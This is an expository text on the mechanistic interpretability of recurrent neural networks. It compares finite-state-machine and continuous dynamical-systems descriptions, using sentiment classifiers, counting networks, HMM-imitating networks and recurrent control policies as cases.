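The best-known case for a continuous description comes from networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) analysed four types of network on three collections of reviews. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance of the hidden states. The roughly 500 approximate fixed points found in this LSTM lay along a single curve from negative to positive.

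At each of these points, one eigenvalue was close to 1, and its direction ran along the curve. Nearly all the others were clearly smaller. If something pushes the hidden state off the curve, it returns, but if something pushes it along the curve, it stays where it ends up. Researchers call this a line attractor. It lets the network keep a running score s:

s(t+1) = λ s(t) + w(x(t+1))

Here w is the amount a word contributes, which is positive for "amazing", negative for "horrible" and close to zero for most words. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. At the end of an average Yelp review of 175 words, the slowest direction therefore still holds about 84% of the first word's contribution, and the next two each hold about 17%.

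This account explains most of what the networks achieve. A classifier that ignores word order and only adds up the words classified 93.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. On the IMDB film reviews, it beat all four types of network. But the linearised LSTM's prediction of the next hidden state is off by about 10%, the errors build up from word to word, and its classifications are much less accurate than the real LSTM's. The running score therefore explains how the network works but doesn't reproduce its answer to every review. It also doesn't fit every network, since one simple recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews had an unstable oscillation.

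### What is lost by cutting the line

Suppose "good" adds 1 to the score, "bad" subtracts 1, and every other word adds nothing. The score starts at 0, and the network approves a review if it ends above 0. We could group the scores into four states: below −4, from −4 to 0, from 1 to 5, and above 5.

These regions meet the output condition but fail the transition condition. In the region from −4 to 0, "good" moves a score of 0 into the next region but keeps the other four scores in the same region. If the five scores are equally common, a method that keeps only the most frequent transition will record that "good" changes nothing. The same happens with "bad". The machine then never leaves its starting state and rejects every review, including one that consists of "good" ten times.

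Keeping the probabilities helps only a little. Each "good" now has a one-in-five chance of moving the machine out of its starting state, so after ten of them the machine still has an 11% chance of rejecting the review, even though the network's score would be 10.

We can make the machine exact by giving each whole number its own state, which takes 41 states for scores from −20 to 20. But real words contribute many different amounts, so a real network would need a much finer division. If the network behind Hou and Zhou's two-state machines for film reviews also kept a running score, two states divided it as coarsely as possible, which may help explain the machines' low fidelity.

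A single score can't distinguish "not bad" from the same two words far apart. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines a GRU trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" affects the next four. The network had a line attractor, and the effect of the modifiers was carried along other directions, where activity decayed quickly. We could describe the modifiers with a small finite machine that counts the words since the last "not", and everything else with a score.

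### More than two classes

Two numbers are enough for a network that sorts news articles into three topics, because only the differences between the three topic scores affect its answer. Scores of 3, 1 and 1 give the same answer as scores of 5, 3 and 3, both now and after any further words, so the two are equivalent states. In general, N − 1 numbers are enough for N topics.

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that trained networks kept track of the topics using one fewer direction than there were topics. With three topics, the hidden states filled a triangle with one corner for each topic, and two directions had long time constants. With four topics, three directions did. The word "football" moved the hidden state towards the sport corner by about the same amount from anywhere in the triangle, so word order made little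 difference.

The labels also affect the shape. Networks that predicted ratings from one to five stars had two slow directions instead of four, and networks that could assign several labels at once had slow points arranged roughly like a hypercube. Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from how often each word occurs in each class, without looking inside the network. Such a prediction is stronger evidence than a shape noticed afterwards, although the number also depended on how strongly training penalized large weights.

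Neither a discrete nor a continuous description fully fits the intent-detection networks studied by Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues. The hidden states form separate clusters for the seven types of request, but a search with the input held at zero found only three to five stable points, along with several saddles. A GRU with 16 units had three stable points and four saddles. A network can have fewer stable points than request types because it gives its answer straight after the last word. The clusters show where the hidden state is when short requests end, and they may not last if the answer is delayed.

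In the second data set, of airline queries, the clusters did not always match the network's answers. Questions about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, yet the network scored only 0.40 out of 1 on them, because its output rule was poorly aligned with that cluster. Questions about aircraft overlapped with neighbouring clusters, but the network scored 0.71 on them. The scores are imprecise, because the test set had only eight questions about flight numbers and nine about aircraft, but they illustrate how extraction by clustering could separate states that lead to the same answer or merge states that lead to different ones.

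### Networks that count

Languages that require counting are the strongest case against finite machines. One example is the language of strings with n a's followed by n b's. A DFA that accepts exactly the strings with n up to some limit N wrongly rejects the string with n = N + 1, however large N is. It also needs 2N + 2 states: N + 1 for the number of a's read so far, N for the number of b's still to come after the first b, and one dead state. A limit of 10 takes 22 states, and a limit of 1,000 takes 2,002.

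One continuous variable, d, can track the count for every n. It starts at 1, halves with each a and doubles with each b. For aaabbb, d goes through 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The string is balanced if d ends at 1 without exceeding 1 along the way and no a follows a b, which takes one more bit to track.

*Representation Beyond Finite States* (Wiles, Blair and Bodén) describes networks with two recurrent units that learned nearly this method. The networks read a stream of such strings and predicted the next letter. They couldn't predict when the first b would come, but after it they could predict the remaining b's and the a that starts the next string. In one network, each a moved the hidden state towards an attracting fixed point with an eigenvalue of −0.775. The first b shifted the state close to a different fixed point, and each further b drove it away from that point with an eigenvalue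 of −1.36. The minus signs mean that the state jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other with each letter. The product of the two eigenvalues is 1.05, so the b's undo the effect of the a's at almost the right rate.

The networks were trained on strings with n up to 11. Many were also correct for 12 and 13, and one was correct up to 18. A machine with states only for the counts in the training strings would have failed at 12. Another training method, which changes the weights at random and keeps only the changes that help, produced a network that worked up to 49. Wiles and colleagues point out that we can describe this network with either a 100-state DFA or four eigenvectors.

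The continuous rule can be the better explanation even if the 100-state DFA is more accurate. The rule predicts success for every n, although the network eventually fails. Wiles and colleagues defend it with an example from Savitch, the set of all strings that contain an odd number of a's and have at most 10 billion symbols. The exact DFA for this set is enormous, and the two-state machine that ignores the length limit is a much better explanation. The same reasoning supports preferring a small machine to a list of tested strings.

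The continuous description also helps explain why the network fails. With an eigenvalue of −0.775, 20 a's shrink the distance from the fixed point to about 0.6% of its original size, so a small amount of noise can erase the count. The mismatch between the two rates also compounds, and in the linear approximation their product of 1.05 becomes an error of almost a factor of three after 20 pairs of letters. This is consistent with Casey's theorem, which implies that no network can count without limit if noise disturbs it.

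Counting was hard to learn because the weights that work lie close to the boundary where a fixed point changes from attracting to repelling. Gradient training repeatedly reached the solution and then moved away from it.

Other networks learned to predict strings of n a's, n b's and n c's. While reading the b's, they counted down the a's along one direction of the state space and counted up the b's along another. They then counted down along that second direction while reading the c's. In one of these networks, the two products of matching eigenvalues were 1.03 and 1.02. This language is one class higher in the Chomsky hierarchy than strings of n a's and n b's, but the network needed only a second pair of matching rates to handle it.

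### Switches driven by noise

A network can also behave as if it had discrete states without having a stable point for each one. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained simple recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few unseen states, each of which produces output symbols with its own probabilities. The simplest one they used had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. The networks received only random noise as input and learned to produce symbols with statistics similar to those of the hidden Markov models.

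When Torre and colleagues turned off the noise, the hidden state always settled at the same point. So the network didn't have the two attractors we might expect, with noise occasionally knocking the hidden state from one to the other. With the noise on, the hidden state moved around a closed orbit with two slow regions, one for each dominant output. It stayed in a slow region until the noise had carried it into what they call a kick-zone, and then crossed quickly to the other region.

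Six of the 150 units triggered these crossings, three for each direction, and two larger groups with about 70 units accumulated the noise. Silencing the trigger units or cutting off the noise that reached them kept the hidden state in its current region. Doubling their activity made it overshoot the other region. Similar changes to units outside these groups did not stop the switching. These interventions are better evidence for the mechanism than the shape of the orbit alone.

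A two-state machine would still summarize the network's output well, but it gives a switch the same probability at every step. In the network, that probability depends on how close the hidden state is to the kick-zone, so an observer who could see the hidden state could often tell when a switch was near. The number of slow regions can also mislead. When the networks imitated a chain of three, four or five states, they changed how the output rule mapped positions on the orbit to outputs, without adding slow regions.

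The usual continuous method, finding fixed points and linearising around them, didn't work well here either. The search finds only the single resting point, and Torre and colleagues say that linearising around it gives limited insight. They had to map the regions by running many short, noisy simulations that started in different parts of the state space.

### Loops in control policies

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents that attempt the same task several times in a row. In one task, the agent must cross a 10-by-10 maze while seeing only the 3-by-3 area around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state. They also used video games and tested simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba.

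After a few attempts, the agents repeated one route, and the hidden state went round the same closed loop each time. To test whether the loop was stable, Li and colleagues disturbed a run slightly and measured how its distance from the undisturbed run changed over 1,000 steps. The distance tended to shrink in trained networks and to grow in networks with random weights. This suggests that the loops are stable limit cycles.

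We can easily write one such loop as a finite machine with a state for each step, like the repeating sequence that Koul and colleagues extracted from a Bowling policy. But the machine can't represent how close one loop is to another. In the trained networks, similar routes had loops that lay close together. Li and colleagues compared the positions of the loops with the shapes of the routes and found ten independent patterns that matched with correlations above 0.7. In a random network made to output the same actions, the correlations dropped sharply after the first three patterns.

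Another experiment tested whether this arrangement matters. It placed the hidden state on the loop for the best route but randomised everything outside the matching directions. The agents then typically settled on that route after about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising only the matching directions removed the advantage.

The loops are less surprising than their arrangement. An agent that repeats a route receives the same inputs each time, and a network that shrinks small differences between its states will settle into a loop when its inputs repeat. Li and colleagues reply that repeated resets are not enough, because the loop must also produce the actions that lead to the same inputs again. They found such loops only in trained networks. However, all their tasks involved repeated attempts. They expect that policies for tasks without resets may instead settle at fixed points or behave chaotically,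 but they have not tested this.

### Choosing a description

These cases suggest several tests that a researcher could run on a network before choosing a description:

| Test | Favours discrete states | Favours a continuous description | Favours a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the hidden state slightly, then continue with normal inputs | The effect disappears | The effect lasts and depends on the size of the push | The effect lasts in a few directions only |
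| Start the network halfway between two recorded hidden states | It soon behaves as it does from one of them | Its behaviour lies in between | The result depends on which directions differ |
| Use longer strings and smaller regions, then minimise | The number of states levels off | The number keeps growing in a regular way | The machine repeats the same small pattern for each value of some quantity |
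| Build the description from short strings and test it on long ones | The machine stays accurate | A formula stays accurate and the machine fails | Only the two together stay accurate |

The choice of inputs matters in the first test. In a counting network, a small push fades while we feed in a's, just as it would near a discrete state. When we then feed in b's, the push grows again and the network miscounts. The noise-driven networks would also not show their normal behaviour if we tested them without noise.

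A discrete description leaves out how similar two states are, how close the network is to switching states, and how its memory drifts over a long input. Leaving these out is an advantage if they don't affect the network's answers. We can also run the extracted state machine on any string and compare its answer with the network's.

A continuous description usually gives up that exactness. The linear approximation holds only near the points where we made it, and the search finds only points that its starting states lead to. Someone also has to interpret each direction, just as someone has to name the states of a machine. The researchers easily recognised a score for reviews because they already knew which words were positive.

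A mixed description can be shorter than a purely discrete or purely continuous one. But the researcher has to decide which differences to assign to the discrete machine and which to the continuous part, and the connection between the two is easy to get wrong. In the sentiment network, for example, the part that tracks "not" has to change how much the next words add to the score. Testing the description on whole reviews would barely test this connection, because the score alone is enough to classify most of them correctly. A useful test would need many short phrases like "not bad", where the correct result depends on both parts.
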